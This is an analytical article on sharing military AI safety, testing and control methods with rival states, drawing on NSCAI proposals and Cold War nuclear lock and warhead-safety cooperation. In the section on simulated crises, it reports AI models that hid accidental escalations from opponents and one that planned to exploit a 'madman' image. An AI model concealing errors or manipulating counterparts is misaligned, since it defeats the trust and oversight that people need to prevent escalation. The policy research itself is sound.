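# Sharing military AI safety and assurance methods with rival states

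## What does sharing military AI safety methods with a rival mean?

Sharing military AI safety methods means that one state (the sharer) gives a rival (the recipient) some of the knowledge that its own armed forces use to keep AI systems from failing or escaping control. This may be a way of testing software, a rule about who must approve a weapon, or an account of an accident. The sharer keeps its weapons and tries to withhold whatever makes them effective. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about a device for controlling nuclear weapons. Supporters of sharing reason that an accident in a rival's forces can harm both sides.

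### What military AI covers

Autonomous weapons get most of the attention. The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross both understand these as weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention, according to Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*. Landmines may fit this definition, as The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* points out, and so may loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. Some of these weapons contain no AI. American weapons have had autonomous functions for more than eighty years, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in 2018 as an advisory body with members from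 government, universities and industry.

Military AI also includes software that does not fire weapons. Target recognition software labels what a camera or radar picks up. Armies have good reason to want it. NSCAI cites a study in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the incidents where US forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Decision support tools sort intelligence, rank targets or propose plans to a commander. Command systems carry data and orders between sensors, headquarters and units, and AI can filter what passes through them, including early warnings of a missile launch. An error in any of these can lead to a strike even when a person gives the order, because that person acts on what the software displays.

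### Assurance, testing and failure data

Test and evaluation is the trials and measurements a military uses to judge whether a system works and is safe to field. For example, before an army fields a loitering munition for attacking tanks, its engineers might fly it over a range with real tanks, wrecks, decoys, lorries and farm machinery, in haze and at dusk, with and without radio jamming. They would count how often the software picks the wrong object and how often it misses a tank, and check whether an operator can still call off the attack in the last seconds.

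No test range can reproduce everything on a battlefield, so someone has to argue from the test results to how the munition will behave where it is used. Assurance is the argument, with its evidence, that a system will behave as its makers intend, within stated limits, in the conditions of its actual use. For this munition, the argument might hold over open desert in daylight but not over a town or in snow.

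Then, in an exercise, the munition dives on a combine harvester. The army keeps the camera images, the software version, the score the software gave the harvester, and the operator's log. These are failure data, which are records of how, when and why a system went wrong in tests, exercises or operations. They are very useful to safety engineers, but sharing them is awkward because a rival learns both how to repair the same flaw in its own munition and which objects to park beside its tanks as decoys.

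In the United States, Pentagon directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons makes part of this work compulsory. As NSCAI described it in 2021, senior officials had to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, and a weapon had to be tested again if its operating state changed. Russia and China had published nothing comparable at that time.

How much a state gives away depends on the level of sharing, which ranges from general norms to raw test data. The munition example shows what the state would hand over at each level.

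| Level of sharing | What the recipient would get in the case of the munition |
|---|---|
| General norms | A statement that armies should test such munitions before using them |
| Policies | The rules on who approves the munition and when it must go back for testing |
| Methods | The way engineers design the trials and decide how many are enough |
| Tools | The software that generates test scenes and scores the results |
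| Failure accounts | A written history of the harvester incident and of the repair |
| Raw test data | The images, sensor readings and scores from every trial |

The risk of capability leakage generally rises further down the table. Capability leakage is the part of the shared knowledge that makes the recipient's weapons more effective or exposes weaknesses in the sharer's. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies much the same dangers in cooperation on AI safety research in general, which can advance a rival's capabilities, pass on sensitive information and create opportunities for harm.

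Opinions differ on how much sharing safety methods must also help a rival improve performance. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, treats safety and performance as separate streams of research, so states could coordinate on safety while holding back work on performance. It notes that commercial laboratories often publish safety research for this reason. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, because a test that measures how well an AI system helps with a cyberattack, for instance, could also help to train the system for one. RAND prefers nontechnical subjects such as risk management procedures and incident reporting. For weapons, RAND's caution seems more accurate, since the pictures that expose the munition's errors would also help to train it to make fewer.

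Documents also leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together, such as a test engineer's sense that a good score came from a test range that was too easy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation that the more complex a technology is, the more its transfer depends on close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

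### Why competition matters

The argument for sharing starts from the risk that states will rush military AI into use. NSCAI warned that if success in battle comes to depend on AI, states may feel pressure to field new and untested systems quickly. They may also prefer designs that react faster, which leave people less time to oversee an attack. An army that spends another year on trials may face a rival that skipped them. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, compared the danger to a stock market flash crash. Trading programs act within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. Scharre asked whether there could be a "flash war", in which military systems react to one another and the fighting escalates faster than people can control.

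Safety knowledge from outside could ease some of the pressure to skip testing. Good tests take time and money to devise, so a rival that is given them has less reason to go without. The sharer benefits too, because a rival's munition could mistakenly hit one of the sharer's ships. RAND draws a parallel with the Cold War, suggesting that the United States may again want to keep its competitors safer for the sake of its own safety.

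Sharing safety methods may not reduce overall risk, because of risk compensation. This means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. RAND makes the same comparison about China, which would probably use more controllable AI in more critical military roles. If that AI were only marginally safer, it might still spark a crisis in those roles. Formal models of arms races show that risk compensation can cancel some or all of the safety benefit.

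### The nuclear devices behind the idea

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without entering the right code. The crew guarding the weapon does not hold the code, and a higher command releases it only when authorising use. A thief or rogue officer can therefore have the bomb and still be unable to set it off. Later versions lock up after a few wrong guesses and are buried deep enough in the weapon to be very hard to bypass.

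An environmental sensing device keeps a nuclear weapon from arming unless the weapon has gone through the motions of a real delivery. These include the sustained acceleration of a launch for a missile warhead, and the release from an aircraft and the fall for a bomb. Accidents such as a fire in storage or a crash on the road do not reproduce those motions, so the weapon stays unarmed.

In the nuclear literature, "safety technology" refers to devices that guard against accidental detonation, such as the environmental sensing device, and "security technology" to devices that guard against unauthorised use, such as the permissive action link (PAL). Neither increases a weapon's range or explosive power, which is a large part of why a state could consider giving them to an enemy.

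The fit with AI is loose. When the munition dived on the harvester in the exercise, its crew was authorized to launch it and it flew just as it would have in a real attack, so a lock would have opened and a motion sensor would have armed the warhead. The fault was that the software misidentified the harvester. A closer equivalent would be a check that stops the munition from attacking when the light, terrain or sensor readings fall outside the conditions in which engineers tested it. This would apply the logic of environmental sensing to software, but engineers would have to know those conditions well, and the check itself could fail.

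### The proposals of Matheny and the Commission

Jason Matheny, a member of the Commission, called for an equivalent control for AI systems, a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was also the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*.

The last of five recommendations in the autonomous weapons chapter of NSCAI's 2021 report concerns proliferation. The Commission recommended that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using a sophisticated autonomous weapon, or from reprogramming it by changing key parameters. It added that, "if appropriate", the United States could share these methods with Russia and China, or potentially with other countries, to prevent such weapons from spreading or countries from losing control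 of them.

This proposal is narrower than later discussion might suggest. It covers security technology that locks out unauthorized users, and it does not offer Russia or China any testing methods. To address their poorly tested systems, NSCAI instead proposed a formal dialogue in which American officials would stress the need for rigorous testing. The United States would work with allies on standards for developing and testing autonomous weapons, and the results would then inform its dealings with competitors.

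In an endnote, NSCAI cites the sharing of PALs as the precedent and dates it to the 1970s, whereas Ding dates it to 1961–63. But NSCAI could not say whether AI had an equivalent, meaning a technology that lowers the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without greatly improving the weapon's performance. It said that if one appeared, the government would have to consider cooperation case by case. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter includes all five recommendations but omits the clause about Russia and China.

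Congress did act on other advice from the Commission, putting 19 of its recommendations into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. That act became law two months before the final report came out, so the figure is no evidence either way about the sharing clause. The technical question stayed open among researchers. In October 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* still treated PALs for AI as a proposal whose feasibility needed study. Matheny went on to lead RAND, whose 2025 commentary uses the PAL as its model for engagement with China but advises that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer.

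### Arms control, hotlines and verification

Unlike arms control, sharing safety methods does not limit what states may build, deploy or use. This makes sharing easier to accept, because states rarely restrain their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same, as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* observes. It also explains how NSCAI could oppose a global ban on autonomous weapons and suggest sharing controls for them in the same chapter. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign even a joint declaration at the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain.

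A hotline carries messages in a crisis. If the munition hits a foreign patrol boat, one government can use the hotline to tell the other that it was an accident, but a better test might have prevented the strike. Prevention matters more as weapons get faster. NSCAI expected AI to reduce the time available to calm a conflict, which would leave less time for a hotline call.

Verification checks whether a state is complying with an agreement. In 2021, NSCAI judged it impractical for autonomous weapons because inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside the weapons, which states were unlikely to grant. It proposed research on records of a weapon's operation that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check. States can share methods without verification, but the sharer may then never learn whether the recipient used them. The recipient, in turn, worries that a tool from an adversary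 may contain a backdoor, a hidden function that lets its maker disable, watch or manipulate a system.

Sharing safety methods is a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that lowers the chance of misreading or accident between rivals. Another such measure in the chapter is an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, which NSCAI would model on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how these systems behave near one another. Academics and former officials often first discuss ideas like these in Track 2 dialogues, where they don't speak for their governments. Chinese experts took an active part in several such dialogues on military AI safety in the year before NSCAI's report, and NSCAI saw this as a possible sign that Beijing wanted official talks.

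## Why would a state want its adversary's military AI to be controllable?

A state has a selfish reason to care how well a rival controls its weapons, because some of the harm from their mistakes falls on other states. If a rival's drone sinks one of the state's ships by accident, the state loses the ship and its sailors, while the rival loses a missile and some reputation. The rival will therefore probably spend less on preventing such accidents than the state would like. The state cannot test or repair the rival's drones, but it may know how to find the faults that cause these accidents, and it can share that knowledge. Sharing makes sense if the accidents it prevents would harm the state more than the help it gives to the rival's forces. A commentary in China-US Focus makes a similar argument about China and the United States, which compete in military AI but would both suffer if either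 lost control of it.

### Who a failure hurts

Some failures hurt only the state that owns the system. If a reconnaissance drone's navigation software fails and the drone crashes in its own country, a rival has no reason to prevent the failure and may welcome it.

Other failures hurt the adversary. Targeting software may fire on a ship nobody meant to attack, or a drone may stray across a border after its operators lose contact.

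Escalation can hurt everyone, including countries outside the dispute. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written for a Track 2 dialogue between American and Chinese experts, Sisson divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis, a weapon or other system acts, the action does damage, and the damaged state responds. If that state also uses AI-enabled weapons, those can fail too, and the cycle can repeat.

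The theft and spread of military AI can also hurt everyone, because a thief can copy a drone's software but not a bomb. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) expect export controls on computing hardware to slow the spread of large language models but not to stop it. Governments already treat this as a shared problem. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that, after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

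The case for sharing rests on preventing unintended attacks, escalation, and the theft and spread of military AI. Helping a rival stop its drones from crashing at home would only give it more working drones. In practice, though, the same fault can harm both the rival and other countries. Software that confuses tanks with harvesters will sometimes waste a munition and sometimes kill a farmer across the border.

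### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Oko, a Soviet satellite system that detected missiles by the infrared glow of their exhaust, reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, was supposed to pass such warnings up the chain of command. He judged this one false because five missiles seemed too few for an American first strike and he did not fully trust the new system. He waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Sisson's list of technical failures includes this kind of error, in which the natural world distorts a signal.

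The United States was in danger that night from a fault in a system it did not own and could not inspect. Good control of its own missiles did not protect it, and neither did deterrence. Deterrence works on a government that is deciding whether to start a war, but Soviet leaders who believed the warning would have thought the war had already begun. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

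Nobody knows how close the two countries came to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and the leaders above him might also have doubted the warning. But Oko had misread its sensors, and Petrov had minutes to decide whether to believe it. Oko was not AI in the modern sense, but AI could reproduce the same problem.

American advice on testing such satellites for false readings caused by sunlight might have prevented the alarm. It would also have given the Soviet Union a better warning system, but a country loses little by improving its rival's warning system unless it is planning a surprise attack.

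### A patrol drone in a contested strait

Suppose a northern state and a southern state both claim a strait. The northern state patrols it with armed drones, which are allowed to fire without an operator's approval if a missile boat attacks a northern vessel. One hazy evening, a southern supply ship turns towards a northern patrol boat to avoid fishing nets. One drone's software misidentifies the supply ship as a missile boat, and the drone fires without an order from anyone in the north, killing nine sailors.

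The southern government knows only that a northern missile has hit its ship. The northern leadership may have ordered the shot, or a local commander may have acted alone. An operator may have pressed the wrong key, a third country may have hacked the drone, or the software may have failed. The south may not even know that software was controlling the drone. In a response to Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, writes that outsiders find it extremely difficult to tell drones that use AI from those that do not.

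Within an hour, the northern government calls to say that the drone malfunctioned. This is true, but it would have said the same if it had ordered the shot to test the south's resolve.

The south has to choose anyway. If it waits and the shot was the start of an attack, it may lose more ships before it acts. If it bombs the drone base and the shot was a mistake, it has started a war over a software fault. It could shoot down the other drones over the strait as a compromise, but their software might treat that as an attack and fire back.

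Making the north's drones more reliable can make the south more likely to retaliate for a mistaken shot. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance that the north orders a shot and a 4% chance that a drone fires by mistake. After a shot, the odds are four to one that it was a mistake, so the south has good reason to wait. Then the north adopts better tests, which cut the chance of a mistaken shot sixteenfold, to 0.25%. If the south knows about the improvement, it will put the odds after a shot at four to one that somebody ordered it, and it will have less reason to wait.

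Better control therefore works best when the rival also learns what can still go wrong. Shoker and colleagues point out that a military's claim of a malfunction is more believable if it had disclosed the weakness before the incident. In the strait, the north could have warned the south a year earlier that its software mistakes supply ships for missile boats in haze. But the north could also order an attack on a hazy day and blame the known fault, so the south would need to see the drone's records to detect the lie. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two countries agree on procedures for notifying each other of AI incidents and reviewing them together.

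Kahl also suggests a mutual pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as one navy shadowing another. If the north kept that pledge, this accident would be much less likely. But Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same exchange, warns that human control is often little more than formal approval. An operator who approves whatever the software proposes would have approved this shot too, and the south would have more reason to think it deliberate because a person had authorised it.

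### Evidence from simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built hidden accidents into a crisis game. Three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from thirty actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a side chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

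Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The prompts invited the models to consider disclosing an accident, but no model told its opponent that an action was unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a severe but lesser nuclear action it had chosen.

The game's rules produced the accidents, so the results don't show how often real weapons fail. They offer some evidence about what happens after a failure, but it is limited because there were only 21 games and no people played. Payne notes that human leaders also tend to explain a rival's behaviour by its intentions rather than by accident or circumstance, so the same misreading could well happen in a real crisis. Silence about an accident is less certain to recur, because a frightened government might well admit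 to one.

AI can also fail as an adviser. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. It varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actually using them in under 2%. The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others.

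The test was multiple choice, had no human answers for comparison, and used general-purpose models rather than systems that a military had set up for its own staff, so it cannot predict what a real headquarters would do. Still, it gives a state reason to hope that its rival asks advisory software the same question many times before relying on it. Recommending that check would reveal almost nothing about anyone's weapons.

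### Arguments against helping

In a war, a state benefits when its enemy's weapons fail. For example, an enemy munition that attacks a harvester instead of a tank leaves the tank undamaged. Some strategists would cause such failures deliberately. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage the AI of any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance. A state that counts on sabotage has little reason to make its rival's AI more robust.

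The argument that a state benefits from flaws in its rival's weapons is strong when those weapons miss, but weaker when they hit the wrong thing, such as a hospital or an early-warning radar. A state can also plan around only the flaws it knows about. Rivals spend far more time in tense peace than at war, and in peacetime a faulty weapon can cause an accident but gives the other side no battlefield advantage.

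A controllable weapon is also easier to use for coercion. A government that trusts its drones to stop on command can send them to circle a neighbour's ships, fire warning shots, and call them off when the neighbour gives way. A related fear in the 1960s was that the Soviet Union would put safer missiles on higher alert.

Unreliable weapons can also coerce, because the victim fears that they will go off by accident. In Payne's games, models sometimes treated their own accidents as an asset. Gemini, for example, planned to hold on to its territorial gains by using the "madman" image that an accident had given it. A victim can at least bargain with a government that controls its drones. But the chance to bargain will not reassure a small state that may have more to fear from an aggressive neighbour's deliberate attacks than from its accidental ones.

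Fear of malfunction may also restrain deployment. An army that expects its drones to hit its own soldiers may not use them, and a rival that helps fix the fault makes deployment more likely. This is the risk compensation examined in formal race models. But this fear restrains only commanders who know about the faults, and competition can override it. The Soviet Union relied on its Oko early-warning system even though the duty officer had doubts. It is also too late to keep AI out of either military altogether. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* notes that the US and China already use it in autopilots, targeting systems and intelligence analysis.

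Finally, a rival already has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, so outside help may be unnecessary. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, neither side's policy depended on the other's, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. But a rival has more reason to prevent failures that hurt itself than to pay for tests that catch a rare peacetime error that would harm foreign sailors. Even a rival that wants such tests may not know how to design them. Its interest in reliability does make it more likely to use the methods it receives.

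### Which systems each argument fits

| System in the rival's forces | Likely result of a failure | Argument that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warning and nuclear command software | Leaders believe that an attack has begun | For helping: escalation would hurt both sides |
| Software that advises commanders in a crisis | Erratic advice to escalate | For helping: escalation would hurt both sides |
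| Drone software that others could steal and copy | A third party gets the weapon | For helping, with locks and access controls |
| Battlefield munitions and their targeting software | The weapon misses or hits a decoy | Against: the failure is an advantage |
| Autopilots and navigation | The owner loses a drone | Against: the owner will fix it anyway |
| New drone swarms that the army does not yet trust | The swarm hits the owner's troops | Against: fear may delay deployment |
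| Armed patrol drones in disputed waters | The drone hits a ship by mistake | Both: control prevents accidents but helps coercion |

Patrol drones are the hardest case. Whether to help a rival make them safer depends on whether its government is more likely to order a shot than the software is to fire by mistake. Help makes sense if the government is cautious and its drones are badly tested. If the government is aggressive and its drones already work well, help would prevent few accidents and might make the drones more useful for intimidation.

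## How did the United States help the Soviet Union and Russia control their nuclear weapons?

The United States helped twice. In the early 1960s it let the Soviet Union know that nuclear weapons could carry coded locks, and left Soviet engineers to build their own. From 1991 it paid for equipment to protect Russian warheads, and American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on safety for more than a decade. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study, which draws on archives and 20 interviews, covers both cases, and many of the scientists have also described the later one.

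### Telling Moscow about the locks

In June 1962 the White House began a crash programme to fit locks called permissive action links (PALs) to American nuclear weapons in Europe, according to the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Only weeks earlier, President Kennedy's advisers were still offering him a choice of ways to do it. The locks were very new when American officials told the Soviet Union about them, between 1961 and 1963.

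They did much of this in public. The Pentagon helped journalists write articles about the locks. In December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 1963 Americans also raised the subject with Soviet counterparts in person, through contacts in Chicago and Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

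The Soviet Union received no lock, drawing or code, but it did not need them. The first PALs were little more than coded switches added to existing weapons, which any country able to build an intercontinental missile could make. The Soviet Union may have lacked the idea and evidence that it was practical. Armed forces tend to dislike such locks because a lock that jams in wartime makes the weapon useless. The news that the United States was locking its own weapons showed that another nuclear power thought this risk acceptable. Later PALs were more complex, and a speech could not have taught anyone to build them.

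Some Americans objected that the locks would make the Soviet Union more willing to put its missiles on full alert. In the early 1960s it stored many warheads apart from their missiles, partly to prevent officers from launching a nuclear attack without permission. This also made a quick launch difficult. If locks could prevent unauthorized launches, the Soviet Union could mount the warheads and keep the missiles ready to fire. The United States would then have less warning of an attack, and a false alarm in Moscow would be more dangerous.

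American officials took the objection seriously but still judged sharing worthwhile, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. Their judgement is easier to defend than it may seem, because Soviet leaders would probably have mounted the warheads in a severe crisis even without locks, and locks matter most in such a crisis. Soviet missiles became readier to fire later in the 1960s, but much of the change came from new rockets that could stay fuelled for long periods.

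The Soviet Union later fitted electronic locks to its nuclear weapons. This shows that it could build them without American hardware, but it doesn't show that McNaughton's speech was the reason. Soviet leaders watched their own officers closely, so they already had a strong reason to want the locks. The American hints may have given them the idea, led them to build the locks a few years sooner, or made no difference.

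### A joint nuclear test in 1988

The help of the 1990s involved much closer contact, and the people who gave it usually trace it to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. The experiment settled the matter. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, explains that each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured it, first in Nevada in August and then at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Both governments ratified the treaty in 1990.

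One measuring method used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet scientists worried that the cable would also pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, which could reveal secrets about the design. They could not easily explain this worry without giving away some of those secrets. The measurement did not need the high-frequency part of the pulse, so the teams filtered it out. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of one of the two Soviet weapon design institutes, recalled this solution in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

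Avrorin considered trust the most important result of the experiment. That trust was limited, because both delegations included intelligence agents, according to *Interview with Troy Wade* (Leavitt, 2004), an oral history of an American official who took part. Each side could assume the other was spying and still learn that the other's scientists kept to what they had agreed.

In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, named the experiment as one of two roots of the later cooperation. These are the memories of people who were proud of their work, but the overlap in participants supports them. Avrorin led the Russian group at an important meeting on warhead safety in 1993. The American group included Paul White of Los Alamos, who had met Soviet scientists during the negotiations for the 1988 tests.

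RAND similarly concludes from the PAL case that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. The 1990s support this conclusion better than the 1960s do, because in the 1960s the United States shared information through a speech in Michigan, which required no working relationship with Soviet engineers.

### Blankets, railcars and containers

As the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, its nuclear weapons lay in several republics that were about to become independent. Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to pay for the safe transport, storage and dismantlement of those weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme supplied secure railcars to carry warheads back to Russia, and Kevlar blankets to protect them from bullets and fragments.

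This equipment goes around a weapon and does not make it more powerful or accurate. A blanket reveals almost nothing about the warhead beneath it. Designing containers for the plutonium cores of dismantled warheads required more information about the weapons. Plutonium gives off heat, so the engineers had to know how large and how hot a Russian core was. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project for Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, remembered both as sensitive subjects. The two sides still agreed on the requirements, including tests for fire and impact. Russia received about 28,000 containers in 1996, according to a history of its storage facility published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

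The programme had opponents in both countries, as Joshi and Kassenova describe in *Cooperative Threat Reduction and Pakistan*. Critics in Congress feared that American money would free Russian money for new nuclear weapons. If Russia would have bought the railcars anyway, the critics were right, because every dollar of aid saved Russia a dollar. The argument is weaker for equipment that Russia would have gone without, and in the early 1990s its government could afford very little. Russian critics suspected that the Americans wanted to collect secrets or undermine the arsenal from within.

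### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

Equipment could protect warheads on trains, but Russian specialists also had questions about how to take them apart safely. During a visit to Los Alamos in December 1992, they asked for a private talk about dismantlement. Rady Ilkaev, a leading Russian weapons scientist, said any cooperation would need careful management and listed some possible topics. He later explained that the Chernobyl disaster had convinced most Russian weapons specialists that rules alone could not prevent accidents. They wanted technology that depended less on people avoiding mistakes, and they thought the Americans were ahead in it.

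The US government was slow to reply, so the laboratories started without a formal agreement. Sandia paid for seminars from its own funds, with permission from the State Department. It kept to safety and security partly because these topics avoided most problems with classified information. By the end of September 1993, the laboratories had 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth only $500,000 in total, and had met several hundred Russian nuclear specialists.

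This early work made the official negotiations easier. The two governments needed only three short rounds in 1994 to agree on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which they signed that December. It covered dismantlement, the protection of warheads in storage and transport, and emergency response. Olga Vorontsova, who worked on the exchange at a Russian weapons institute, recalled that its specialists sorted information into what they could never exchange, what they could discuss only with each other, and what anyone could know. Most of the exchange concerned the second category.

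Some of the help was specific. In 2000 American scientists described how a solvent called dimethyl sulfoxide could dissolve high explosive that had stuck to other parts of a warhead. Prising the explosive loose can detonate it. One Russian response was that the United States "has given us a gift". The solvent makes a warhead safer to take apart without making it more powerful.

The Americans refused other requests. After a meeting between the two ministers in charge, the Russians believed that the United States would supply modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, and the Russians resented this for years. Such computers can model how a warhead ages, which helps keep it safe, but they can also help design better warheads.

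### TOBOS

TOBOS, whose Russian name means "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems", was the project that came closest to Russia's working arsenal. It grew out of an earlier system that used sensors to monitor warheads inside their storage containers. Guards could tell, without opening a container, whether someone had tampered with it or it had moved.

Russian institutes and companies designed this system themselves, with American advice. Sandia was developing a similar one, and each side gave the other a copy to test. Both systems worked and did much the same job. TOBOS then took the Russian version to the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the defence ministry that looks after Russia's nuclear weapons. At a military research centre in St Petersburg, the directorate's specialists tested versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains. Andrey Sviridov, a Russian engineer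 on the project, said the ministry later used some of the technology at its facilities.

According to Ding, both sides also avoided sharing data on weapon performance and the codes that control weapons. This was possible because the system monitors the container. An engineer can judge whether a sensor will detect an open lid without knowing how powerful the warhead is or how to arm it. Russia also used equipment its own people had built, so it had less reason to fear a backdoor.

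TOBOS is a better model for military AI than McNaughton's speech, because few AI testing methods are as simple as a coded switch. But monitoring a container is easier to keep separate from a weapon's performance than testing targeting software, which requires an engineer to study what the weapon is supposed to hit.

### Negative guidance

Experts can advise on a foreign design without revealing their own. American officials had done this with France in the 1970s, when the law restricted what they could say about nuclear weapons. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track, a practice that became known as "negative guidance".

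An American expert who only answers a foreign team's questions can still reveal a secret design, because every "no" gives the team information. Suppose the team has sixteen possible designs, of which one works. If each answer rules out half of those that remain, four answers are enough to find it, even though the expert never describes it. The expert reveals less if the team already has a nearly finished design and asks about a single fault.

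Negative guidance can also extend to subjects other than safety. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that the United States had also used it to help France with its missiles and warheads. The United States could accept this because France was an ally and a stronger French arsenal threatened the Soviet Union. With Russia, the experts also needed an agreement about which questions they would not answer.

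### How the cooperation ended

The exchange was renewed in 2000 with new money and a wider scope that included arms control and monitoring the destruction of warheads. Several Sandia veterans told the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that the exchange then lost its focus. The new subjects were also more sensitive. An inspector may have to measure something secret about an object to confirm that it is a real warhead, whereas discussing lightning protection doesn't raise that problem. The laboratories developed monitoring techniques, but neither government put them to practical use.

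In 2003 Russian officials told one institute not to sign new contracts. The agreement expired in 2005, and talks about extending the cooperation stalled over who would pay for an accident and who would own any inventions. Ding writes that the exchange ended in 2007, while one Sandia participant remembered closing the last projects by 2009. In 2012 Russia announced it would not renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement. By then it could pay for its own nuclear security and was less willing to let Americans into its military sites.

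Hecker judges the whole effort very favourably in *Epilogue* (2023). Nearly 25 years after the Soviet collapse, Russia's nuclear complex had suffered no serious nuclear accident, and nobody had stolen or sold a weapon. This record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the Americans contributed. Russia's own guards and scientists did most of the work, and Russia might have avoided an accident even without help.

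### Was Russia still a rival?

In the 1990s Russia was a much weaker rival than the Soviet Union had been. Joshi and Kassenova attribute the success of Nunn-Lugar partly to Russia's economic crisis and to a "honeymoon" in relations with the United States. Yuri Barmakov, who directed the institute that worked on TOBOS, said his colleagues first joined out of curiosity and a need for money, and that even small contracts helped a great deal. Another Russian scientist, Rodion Voznyuk, denied that money was the main reason and stressed the wish to talk with American colleagues. Both motives could be sincere, but China today needs American money far less than Russia did then.

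The United States also had less to lose. In the 1990s it was much more afraid that Russia would lose control of its weapons than that Russia would improve them. If some American advice had made a Russian warhead slightly more reliable, the balance of power would hardly have changed. In a close race over military AI, a similar improvement to a rival's system could matter a great deal.

Russia still kept thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the United States, and many American officials still regarded it as an enemy. Russian scientists worked under strict limits. One of them, quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), could not remember either side abusing the other's trust. Vorontsova concluded that the exchange showed that countries can cooperate on sensitive matters without being political friends. The history of the exchange only partly supports this,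 because the work shrank as Russia recovered and relations worsened.

The sharing in the 1960s is better evidence about a true rival, because the Soviet Union was strong and hostile and the two countries had just come close to nuclear war over Cuba. But the United States shared only an idea, which it could state in public and Soviet engineers could use on their own. Neither case shows a state giving detailed technical help to a strong rival during an arms race, which sharing most methods for testing military AI would require.

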